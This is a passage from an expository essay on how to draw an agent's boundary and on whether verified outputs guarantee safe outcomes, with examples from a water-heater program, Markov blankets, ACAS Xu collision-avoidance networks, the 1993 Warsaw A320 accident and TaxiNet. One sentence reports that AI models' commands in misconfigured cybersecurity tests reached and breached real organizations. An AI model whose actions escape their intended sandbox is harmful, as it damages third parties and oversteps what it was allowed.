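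Test results need the same care. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* says that small changes in how the surrounding software formats a prompt, describes a tool or stores memory can noticeably change what a model does. Clumsy software can make a model look less capable than it is, and a minor repair can then bring a sudden improvement. A test score therefore describes the model and the software together, so anyone who reports it as a fact about the model alone has moved the boundary without saying so.

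The paper treats the placing of control as a design decision and describes three directions that it could take:

- In bounded services, the model plans, checks or advises, and people keep the authority to act. The model can still influence events by persuading them or by giving bad advice.
- In Cartesian agents, the model and engineered software share control. Developers can log, limit and inspect what crosses between them, but everything the model needs to know has to fit through a narrow channel of text.
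- In integrated agents, training puts memory, stopping and recovery from errors inside the learned system. This may make the agent more robust, but leaves fewer points at which an outsider can intervene.

The paper predicts a drift towards integrated agents. Developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of tool calls, and the model can then learn when to retry or stop, which engineers used to write into the software. The model then makes more of the decisions, though the message format may stay the same and a diagram of the system would show the boundary in the same place. The paper bases this prediction on architecture and incentives, and reports no experiment that measures the drift.

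### Whether every claim becomes arbitrary

If the answer depends on the frame, it may seem that nobody can be wrong. The maker of the heating unit and its owner could each choose the frame that suits them, and they would have no fact to disagree about.

But once someone states the frame by writing down the options, the environments and the worlds, "the agent can prevent heating" is either true or false, and anyone can find out which by reading the table. Without a frame the claim is incomplete, just as "the passenger is moving at 100 km/h" is incomplete until we know whether the speed is relative to the train or the track. The modeller chooses the table's rows and columns, but the world determines what goes in the cells, such as what happens when the program commands no heat and the relay is stuck. A modeller who leaves out the column for a stuck relay is in effect predicting that the relay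 won't stick, and is wrong if it does.

Different frames also constrain each other. Garrabrant and colleagues define a morphism from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) as a pair of functions g: A → B and h: F → E for which

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, for every a in A and f in F.

There is a morphism from the frame of the program alone to the frame of the program with a working relay. The function g maps "command heat" to closed contacts and "command no heat" to open ones, and h maps the second frame's only environment to "relay works". Therefore, whatever the program can ensure alone, it can also ensure together with the relay, because if a ensures S, then g(a) ⋆ f equals a · h(f), which lies in S for every f. There is no morphism in the other direction, since it would have to map open contacts to a command that stops the heat even when the relay is stuck, and no command does this. So if the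 maker says the program can guarantee something and the owner says the complete unit, with a working relay, can't, one of them has made a mistake, even though they use different frames.

People can still misuse the freedom to choose a boundary. A manufacturer does this if it sells its product as a complete thermostat but, after an accident, defends it as only a program. The remedy is to set the boundary in writing before anything goes wrong. The choice of boundary depends on the purpose of the claim, unless the system's own dynamics determine one, as some researchers hope.

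## The case that the boundary can be found in a system's dynamics

Some researchers hope to find an agent's boundary in a system's behaviour over time, instead of choosing it themselves. They are looking for an equivalent of a cell's membrane, which exists whether or not a biologist draws it. One proposal is to identify which information about the agent survives at a distance. Another is to find variables that statistically separate inside from outside, and a third is to determine what the system would do if its actions had different effects.

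### What is still visible from far away

The alignment researcher John Wentworth grants that an agent has no sharp boundary up close. Air molecules strike a person's skin all the time, and few people would call each collision an observation. But most of this detail has little effect far away. For example, two distant stars affect each other through their masses, momenta and positions, while the churning of gas inside one makes almost no difference to the other.

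Let X be everything about one part of a system, Y everything about a distant part, and f(X) a summary of X. The summary is good enough if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so that anyone who knows f(X) learns nothing more about Y from the remaining details of X. In practice this holds only approximately. Wentworth calls the agent's summary its actions and the environment's summary its observations. The noisy things in between wipe out the rest.

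Suppose somebody runs a bath an hour from now. By then the heating program will have issued 60 commands, which could come in 2⁶⁰ different patterns. If the tank loses no heat, the change in temperature depends only on how many of the 60 were heat commands. That count has 61 possible values, so the temperature change summarizes the commands in less than 6 bits out of a possible 60. The relay is close enough to the program for every command to matter. The summary therefore depends on the distance as well as on the agent, and someone has to choose how far away to measure. Distance here can also mean how much an observer is able to detect, since a technician with a probe on the circuit board can read voltages that the bather never will.

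Wentworth also uses distance to exclude rocks, to which an observer could otherwise attribute goals. He counts something as an agent only if it steers things far from itself. A rock in the corner has little effect on the rest of the room, whereas a heating program keeps water in another part of the house within a narrow temperature range.

### An agent that doesn't know its own input

On this account, the tank program's input is the water's temperature, and the sensor reading is only evidence about it. If the water is at 58.6 °C and the sensor shows 57.9 °C, the input is 58.6 °C, and the program has only the inaccurate reading. Wentworth accepts this consequence. Nothing in the high-level description corresponds to the value that arrives in the register, though one could still define the input as that value.

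The rule for outputs is clearer. An agent's outputs are whatever it treats itself as choosing when it plans. A driver may plan by choosing the car's movements, which would put the car inside the boundary. The tank program's output is the command, and the relay counts as part of the noise between the program and the water. This matches the second row of the earlier table of measurement points, where inputs are measured at the water and outputs at the command. Compared with a boundary at the sensors and actuators, the output stays in the same place and the input moves outwards past the sensor. The program alone can then no longer guarantee that it meets its specification, because that also depends on the sensor.

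An advantage of this approach is that small changes in the boundary's position hardly matter. The sensor's tip, its cable and the register all carry nearly the same information about the water, so a boundary at any of them gives nearly the same summary. This is no longer true when a part between two possible boundaries fails. Once the relay sticks, the command and the contacts carry different information about the water, so the choice of which one to treat as the output matters again.

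### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside once we know their values. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, according to Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. In a network whose arrows show direct influences, a variable's blanket consists of whatever directly influences it, whatever it directly influences, and whatever else influences the latter. If V is the inside, E the outside and B the blanket, the condition is

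P(V, E | B) = P(V | B) × P(E | B).

For the tank, B would contain the reading and the command, V the program's memory, and E the relay, the water and everything else.

The idea became well known through the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, anything that persists must act to stay within the range of states that make it what it is, and its blanket separates it from everything else. Friston thinks the surface of a cell may be a blanket but that a candle flame can't have one, because the moving gas destroys any pattern almost at once. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) use blankets to turn the common idea that perception and action form the mind's boundary into precise criteria.

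Memory can violate the condition. Suppose the program counts its heat commands while an electricity meter on the wall records the heater's consumption. After 1,000 minutes of heating, the counter has gone up by 1,000 and the meter by 33.3 kWh. The present reading and command give almost no information about either number, but each number can be calculated from the other. So the inside and outside are dependent even given the blanket, although they interacted only through the reading and the command. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), who study loops of perception and action, raise this objection and propose "causal blankets" instead, which relate the past of one side to the future of the other. They show that such a blanket exists between any two coupled random processes, so finding one doesn't show that either process is an agent.

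### Measuring leaks over time

The mathematician Andrew Critch also brings time into the definition. He splits the state of the world at time t into the inside Vₜ, the environment Eₜ and two parts of the boundary: an active part Aₜ, which the inside mainly controls, and a passive part Pₜ, which the environment mainly controls. The boundary can leak in two directions:

- infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ);
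- exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ).

Infiltration is the number of bits of information that the present outside state gives about the next inside and active states, beyond what the present inside, active and passive states already give. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. Critch then combines the values for all time steps, for example by averaging them. The counter and the meter no longer cause trouble, because the counter's present value and the present command determine its next value, so the meter adds no information about it.

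Suppose the heating computer stands in a room that is hot in half of all minutes, at random. In a hot minute, the heat flips a certain stored bit with probability 0.1, and in a cool minute it never does. The program's only sensor is in the water and says nothing about the room. The uncertainty about an event with probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Someone who knows the bit's present value but not the room's state expects a flip with probability 0.05, which leaves H(0.05) ≈ 0.286 bits of uncertainty. Someone who also knows that state has H(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits of uncertainty in hot minutes and none in cool ones, or about 0.235 on average. The infiltration is the difference, about 0.05 bits per step.

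This figure measures information, not damage, so it is the same whether the flipped bit is in an unused part of the memory or changes the threshold from 58 to 62. If flips happened in 5% of minutes regardless of the room, the infiltration would be zero, because the room's state would carry no information about them. Connecting a room thermometer to the program would also reduce the infiltration to zero, because the room's state would then be part of Pₜ, even though the bit would flip as often as before. Infiltration therefore detects influences that are missing from the list of inputs, but it doesn't show whether the agent copes with the influences on the list.

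If the infiltration is zero, a rule that takes only Vₜ, Aₜ and Pₜ can give the exact probabilities of the next inside and active state. Proofs about programs assume a rule of this kind. If there is any infiltration, every such rule is at least slightly wrong.

A boundary with small leaks doesn't necessarily enclose an agent, though. If we count the whole world as inside, nothing is left outside to leak in, and both measures are zero. Because Critch is mainly interested in living systems, he also requires the inside and the boundary to make decisions together that keep the boundary in existence. A cell repairs its membrane, but the tank program does nothing to protect its circuit board. The measures also depend on which histories we consider. If all the records come from a winter when the room was never hot, infiltration is zero and the boundary looks perfect.

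### Whether a blanket is a real boundary

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses blankets to fix the limits of the mind, which on his view begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where commands to the muscles leave. Clark agrees that organisms have blankets but argues that each organism has many and that they can change. The organs, cells and parts of cells in a person's body have their own blankets, nested one inside another. Blankets also change over a lifetime, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. A person who wears spectacles sees by means of them, but if the spectacles get lost, they become another object to look for.

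Hohwy objects to including tools within an agent's boundary. If a forgetful man's notebook is part of his mind, then his mind both represents the notebook and partly consists of it, which seems to require two overlapping agents in one body. Hohwy also thinks the system that keeps itself going over the long run is most likely just the biological organism. Clark replies that an agent which persists is a process that keeps rebuilding its boundary, so the man is the same agent before and after he picks up the notebook, even though his boundary changes. Clark thinks that which blanket we emphasize depends on what we want to explain.

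The tank also has several candidate boundaries, such as the program, the program with its relay, and the whole heating unit. If Clark is right, the dynamics determine a list of possible boundaries, and the modeller chooses among them. This is close to the view that agency depends on a frame, but the list still excludes many boundaries. For example, it excludes one that runs through the middle of the processor and leaves half its signals undeclared, because that boundary would leak heavily at every step.

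In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) question whether a blanket is a real thing in the world. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for reasoning within a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their surroundings. Pearl blankets have empirical support but can't settle much in philosophy. Friston blankets could do more, but only with strong theoretical assumptions, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics doesn't supply the metaphysical premises. The electricity meter shows the difficulty, because leaving it out of the model removes most of the dependence between the program's counter and the outside. The reading and command then come close to being a blanket again, although nothing in the house has changed.

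The mathematics is also in dispute. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined an early formulation of Friston's theory. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, counted seven observations in the critique and replied that some were correct but none undermined the principle. Part of the exchange concerns which parts of a system with a blanket can influence each other directly. Statistical independence does not always coincide with physical separation. The counter and the meter are dependent without a direct connection, while an unprotected circuit board in a room whose temperature never varies will show no dependence on the room.

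*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), one of the replies published with Bruineberg and colleagues' 2022 paper, holds that the possible readings form a continuum, from blankets as useful tools to blankets as real features of the world. In a separate exchange about how common blankets are, Raja and colleagues argued that some interesting systems have none, which would put those systems outside Friston's theory. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers that as a system gains more variables, the probability of finding a blanket between its parts approaches 1. This result is about "soft" blankets, which may leak, and a blanket index measures how far they are from perfect. The result extends the theory's reach, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use blankets to find agents, because a property that nearly every large system has can't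 distinguish agents from other large systems, such as clouds.

### Changing what the actions do

A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will block the water as well as a stopper designed for the purpose. If the pipe were wider, a designer who knew this would make a bigger stopper, but the rock would stay the same size. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

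Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. When an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change starts to choose left.

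The experimenter has to change the rule that places the cheese, and not only its position on one occasion. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a second variable, its mechanism, which states how it depends on the others. If the experimenter changes a mechanism for many trials in a row, the mouse can learn about the change and adapt to it. A surprise in a single trial comes too late to affect the mouse's policy. The full test goes through the variables in pairs:

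1. Hold every other variable and mechanism fixed, vary one mechanism, and see whether the other responds. For the mouse, its decision rule responds both to the placing of the cheese and to the slipperiness of the ice.
2. Cut the effects of the variable whose mechanism was varied. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. The response to the cheese survives this step, because getting the cheese is the last link in the chain.
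3. Cut the effects of the variable that responded. If the mouse's choice no longer moves it, it stops adapting to the cheese too, which shows that it was adapting for the sake of what its choice brings about. Its choice therefore counts as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms label every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents always respond optimally to the experimenter's changes, and that the experimenter can make each variable any deterministic function of the variables that influence it. Under weaker conditions, the method still finds the decisions but may label other things as decisions too. The experiments are easy to run in a software simulation but often impossible in a house or a company.

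The heating program fails the test. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the program would go on commanding "heat" below 58 °C and make the water colder. If its designers had known about the change, they would have written a different program. Kenton and colleagues conclude that thermostats in general are not agents by themselves, but that a thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the policy, once frozen, does not. A controller that tried both commands from time to time and learned which one warmed the water would pass the test by itself.

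An agent that includes the design office is an awkward result for someone who has to verify the installed program, but the test does help place the relay. If the designers buy the relay as a finished part, only the program's rule would change in response to the cooler, so the command is a decision and the state of the contacts isn't. If they also build the relay and could reverse its wiring, the contacts may count as a decision too. The output is then wherever somebody was able to adapt the system for the sake of its effects. The maker and the owner can investigate where that was, but the answer would establish who could have designed the unit differently, not which part failed.

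### The observer returns

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues derive beliefs from dynamics but conclude that an observer is still needed. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, but they proved less than that. Virgo and colleagues prove a different version, in which an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having a model.

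Let x be the agent's state and y the environment's state, and let G be the set of pairs (x, y) that count as good. The agent regulates if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the two systems, running together, never leave once they are in it. For any such R, an observer can say that an agent in state x believes the environment to be somewhere in

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

According to the theorem, these beliefs always update consistently with what the agent does and senses, and always imply that its goal is met. Conversely, beliefs with these two properties guarantee regulation if they are consistent in at least one state.

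The set R is an invariant, like the one in the proof about the tank. After each reading, the program is in the state "heat" or "no heat". R can pair "heat" with any water temperature below 59 °C, and "no heat" with any temperature below 59.3 °C. (The theorem covers deterministic systems, so the sensor's errors have to be a hidden part of the environment's state.) An observer can then say that a program in the state "heat" believes the water is below 59 °C. Another observer could pair "no heat" with any temperature up to 60 °C, and the system would never leave that set either. The two observers would attribute different beliefs to the same program, and both would satisfy the theorem.

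Some of these beliefs are trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, but it has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues see no need to take such an interpretation seriously. They accept that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. But the observer has to choose which part is the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it, and the theorem applies only once the boundary is drawn. They suggest ways to remove the observer, such as studying every possible division into agent and environment, scoring the divisions numerically, or giving priority to the goal of continuing to exist. Infiltration and exfiltration could serve as such scores.

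### What a verifier can use

A verifier who treats the program as a function from readings to commands can use these ideas to test that assumption. They could run the unit in a hot room and then a cool one, with the same starting memory and the same sequence of readings, and compare the commands. If the commands differ more often in one room than in the other, something not on the list of inputs is affecting the program. Heating the room deliberately, as Kenton and colleagues would recommend, means the verifier doesn't have to wait for hot weather to get the records they need. The maker and the owner can each repeat the experiment, regardless of which boundary would favor them after an accident.

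Passing such a test doesn't prove that the boundary is tight. Suppose the chance of a flip in a hot minute is one in a million instead of one in ten. The infiltration is then about half a millionth of a bit per minute, and a flip happens about once in 3.8 years. A year's log would have about a 77% chance of containing no flips, in which case the estimated infiltration would be zero. Across 10,000 homes, though, there would be about 2,600 flips a year. Proving that the boundary is tight requires an upper limit on the leak that holds in all the conditions the equipment may meet, and none of these methods provides one. For now, that limit has to come from engineering, such as memory that detects and corrects its own errors.

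The methods also need a list of variables to start with. Kenton and colleagues assume that somebody has specified how to measure and set each one, and both Wentworth and Critch begin with a detailed description of the whole system. The leaking pipe above the computer can't show up as infiltration if nobody recorded the damp. The methods can also identify different agents. In the tank example, leak measures could identify the program or the whole heating unit, while the test for adaptation identifies the designers. A contract for the tank would still have to specify which of them must keep the water below 60 °C.

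## Whether correct outputs make outcomes safe

If the contract makes the heating program's maker responsible only for the program's commands, the tank's owner is still quite well protected, because the effect of those commands on the water can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic. Predicting from commands whether an aircraft will keep clear of another one is harder. Researchers have studied the same collision-avoidance program both ways, first its outputs and later the resulting flights, and the second study found dangers that the first could not have found.

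The program belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that the FAA has been developing to replace the one now required on large airliners. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, advises an aircraft (the "ownship") which way to turn when another (the "intruder") comes near. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

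### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that these networks give sensible advice. Each network receives the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

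Reluplex checks whether a network has a given property by searching for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds. In a network with 300 nodes that compute max(0, x), each of these nodes either passes on its input or outputs zero. If we knew which nodes were passing on their inputs, the network would reduce to linear equations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities. It temporarily allows node values that don't satisfy max(0, x), corrects them one node at a time, and considers a node's two cases separately only when corrections keep failing.

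| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 ran out of time |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
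| The advice is consistent within a given region of inputs (six properties) | 1 each | Four proved; one violated; one ran out of time |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn for a while after the intruder has stopped being a threat. The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it. The proofs were slow, with the first row taking about 110 hours of computing. They also relied on rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues say does not give a full guarantee.

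All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each relates one set of inputs to one set of scores. The property in the third row guarantees that the network advises a turn when the intruder is directly ahead. It doesn't guarantee that the turn is in a useful direction or sharp enough, or that the next second's advice won't reverse it. Katz and colleagues mention, as future work, verifying that an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions.

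### Flying the advice

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted that verification under assumptions that favor the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship obeys every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. The system fails if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, which is called a near mid-air collision in aviation.

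Their method works backwards from the failures:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and finding its answer to one of them only requires running it.
2. Divide all possible failures into groups. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 groups.
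3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Keep only the positions from which the network would have given the advice that leads to the failure, and repeat.
4. If a trail gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, some flight begins safely and ends in a near collision. If every trail dies out, the rounded system is safe.

Because rounding might have caused the failure, they then replay the flight with the original networks and no rounding.

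The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and failures also occurred in the replays. In one failure, a slow ownship gets its first advice to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but can't get away in time. A longer range might fix this. In a second, more worrying failure, the ownship is already moving out of the path of an intruder coming up from behind when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved, and Bak and Tran suspect this jump is the cause.

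Favourable assumptions make a finding of failure like this one stronger. A real flight could come close to having perfect sensors and a steady intruder, so a failure under those conditions can't be attributed to noise or a reckless pilot. The same assumptions would have made a proof of safety weaker, since it would not have covered an intruder that turns. Bak and Tran did get one such proof, for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, and it covers only the system with rounded inputs.

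Simulation would probably have missed many of the failures that the backward search found. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, an average of about 17 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, the average was 0.07. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no failure involved an ownship flying faster than about 450 feet per second, but the backward search found one at about 880.

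Someone who favors proofs at the interface can fairly answer that this doesn't count against them, because the ten properties were the wrong ones. They describe what engineers expect good advice to look like, and nobody had deduced from them that aircraft stay apart. In Jackson's terms, there was a specification S and a requirement R, but no proof that E, S ⊢ R.

### Working out which advice is safe

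Another group, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, had already started from the requirement. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) studied the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, which advises pilots to climb or descend. It used a hybrid model, in which advice changes in steps while the aircraft move continuously, as in the logic of Platzer, a member of the group. The group aimed to determine the positions and speeds at which each piece of advice is safe under a precise set of assumptions, as the longer version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), explains. They then compared these positions and speeds with the real system's advice and found cases in which the two conflicted.

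A simplified calculation illustrates such a result. Two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, and the pilot of one is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Suppose the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the required speed in 3.1 seconds, gaining 39 feet, and takes another 2.4 seconds to bring the total gain to 100 feet. If 100 feet of separation is enough, the advice is safe when given at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft would meet.

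The result is a rule about inputs and outputs: this advice shouldn't be relied on if the inputs show less than 10.6 seconds to go. Anyone can check a table or a network against the rule without simulating any flights. An interface proof can therefore secure an outcome, provided somebody has first derived the rule from a model of the world. Advice that breaks the rule isn't always bad, though. With three seconds left, no advice to climb or descend will produce 100 feet of separation, and the system still has to advise something.

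The rule also depends on the intruder flying level. If the intruder starts to climb at the same time and rate as the ownship, the two gain no vertical separation. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out that earlier analyses severely restricted what the intruder may do, which limits how far those analyses' guarantees apply to real encounters. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which both aircraft make decisions.

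### A landing in Warsaw

An assumption about the world can also fail while everything on board works as specified. Jackson gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died.

Reverse thrust directs an engine's airflow forwards to slow the aircraft on the ground. In the air it can be disastrous, so the software blocks it until the aircraft has landed. Jackson reduces the design to three links:

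- reverse thrust is available ⇔ the wheel sensors send pulses (the specification);
- the wheel sensors send pulses ⇔ the wheels are turning (an assumption about the sensors);
- the wheels are turning ⇔ the aircraft is moving on the runway (an assumption about the world).

The sign ⇔ means "if and only if". Together the links imply the requirement that reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. In Jackson's account, the first two links held at Warsaw but the third didn't. The tyres slid on a film of water, so the wheels weren't turning properly although the aircraft was moving fast.

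The Polish commission's 1994 accident report gave a more complicated account. The reversers stayed locked until weight compressed both main landing gear legs, whether or not the wheels were turning. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, could deploy when both legs were compressed or when the wheels were turning fast. The crew had been warned of wind shear and came in fast and slightly banked, with the wind now behind them. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers deployed only after the left leg touched down. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel rotation, began working about four seconds later. The commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions, and named the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual as contributing factors.

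Jackson simplifies the case by replacing several braking systems and two kinds of sensor with one of each, and by leaving out the crew and the wind. His argument still holds when these details are restored, because "both legs are compressed" is also a substitute for "the aircraft is on the runway". The substitute was false for nine seconds while the aircraft rolled on one leg and used up more than a quarter of the runway. A proof that the software followed its rule would have been correct throughout. The designers could not simply have relaxed the rule, because that would have made reverse thrust in the air more likely.

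The assumption that fails can also be about what an agent's commands are connected to. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that commands Anthropic's models issued in misconfigured tests reached real organizations. The same commands would have harmed nobody in a sealed simulation.

### Steering by a camera

Both ACAS Xu and the Airbus receive inputs that represent physical quantities, such as a distance or a wheel speed. When the input is a camera image, it is hard to state which outputs are correct, as Dalrymple and colleagues argued using the example of pedestrians and pixels. One workaround is to measure how often the perception network is wrong and include those error rates in a model of the closed loop.

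*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways position as one of five classes and its heading as one of three. The researchers ran it on 11,108 images with known answers and counted how often it reported each class for each true class. It got the position class right for 62% of images and the heading class right for 70%.

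The model replaces the camera and the network with probabilities calculated from the counts. When the aircraft was far over to one side, the network classified 101 of 398 images correctly and put 152 in the centre class. In the model, an aircraft in that position is therefore classified as being in the centre with probability 152/398, or 0.38. The controller steers according to the class, the aircraft moves, and the model draws a new class. Software can then calculate the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway.

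Although the network's accuracy was only 62%, many of its errors do little harm. When the aircraft was slightly to one side, the network usually placed it in the centre, and it reported the opposite side for only 4 of 2,693 images. The controller therefore hardly ever steers the wrong way. More often it briefly fails to steer, and it can correct this with the next image. Like the 35 acceptable violations in ACAS Xu, these errors show that wrong outputs don't always make an outcome unsafe.

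The calculation assumes that the network's errors on different images are independent. If they are, the probability that it places an aircraft in the centre five times in a row when the aircraft is far to one side is 0.38⁵, or about 0.8%. But five consecutive images show nearly the same stretch of taxiway in the same light, so if the network is wrong about one, it may well be wrong about all five.

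A later study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), partly addresses this by measuring TaxiNet's error rates separately for bright and dark images. Suppose a network misreads 10% of bright images and 70% of dark ones, and half of all trips take place in the dark. Pooling the images gives an error rate of 40% and a probability of about 1% for five errors in a row. Calculating that probability separately for bright and dark trips and averaging the results gives (0.1⁵ + 0.7⁵)/2, or about 8%. Splitting by light doesn't help with other causes of repeated errors, such as a worn centre line, and the measured rates don't cover airports missing from the images.

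### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers run separate competitions for open-loop and closed-loop proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) covers open-loop properties, and its benchmarks still included the ACAS Xu networks. For closed loops, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems, including a car keeping its distance, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft.

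The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the tools follow most systems for only 1 to 20 seconds. At each time step, a tool computes an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach. Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the excess carries into the next step. For the docking problem, simulated flights looked stable but the enclosure grew without limit, so no tool solved the original problem. For the quadrotor, one tool finished in 33 seconds and another took nearly an hour. A third succeeded only after the range of starting positions and velocities was shrunk by a factor of 100 in each of six dimensions. Training can make verification faster. The CORA tool needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a small robot, but about 2 seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertainty about its own state.

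Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability "the central obstacle". They combine the enclosures with methods that made open-loop verification fast, and their tool gives a result for 10 of the 12 problems in the 2025 competition, which the 2026 one reused. In their discrete-time version of the problems, eight of the 12 specifications hold, and the tool proves six of those. It gives no result for the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft. Bak and Tran's method works on a network of any size because it only runs the network, but it needs inputs few enough to list, which rules out cameras.

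The same controller can get a different verdict when the model of the world changes. In one problem from the 2026 competition, a controller updates its command to a pendulum every 0.05 seconds. Three of the tools proved that the pendulum meets its specification. The fourth models the network as responding continuously, and the pendulum then violates the specification. The pendulum also violates it in the version by Akinwande and colleagues, where both the controller and the physics update in steps.

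In another of the problems, whether the aircraft stays safe depends on how the pilot responds to the network's advice. The ownship is descending at speed v towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below, and must stay more than 100 feet above it at each of the next ten seconds. If the advice makes the pilot pull up at once with acceleration a, the ownship loses v²/(2a) feet before it levels off, so the smallest gap is 129 − v²/(2a) feet. The competition used a "middle" response of 9.4 feet per second squared and a "worst" one of 8.05.

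| Speed of descent (ft/s) | Smallest gap, middle response | Smallest gap, worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 109 ft | 105 ft |
| 22.5 | 102 ft | 98 ft |
| 25.5 | 94 ft | 89 ft |
| 28.5 | 86 ft | 79 ft |

The tools' verdicts in the report by Sasaki and colleagues agree with this calculation in all eight cases. At 22.5 feet per second the networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with a slightly gentler one. ("Unsafe" is a cautious word here. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so a gap of 98 feet breaks the specification without being a near collision.)

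### How to settle it for a particular system

One test that doesn't require looking inside the program is to replace it with the worst program that still obeys the specification, then check whether the requirement holds in the model of the world. The tank passes because the proof about its water relied only on the program obeying its specification. The two ACAS Xu rules for an intruder directly ahead fail, because a program that always orders a strong left turn in that situation obeys both rules and will sometimes turn into the intruder's path.

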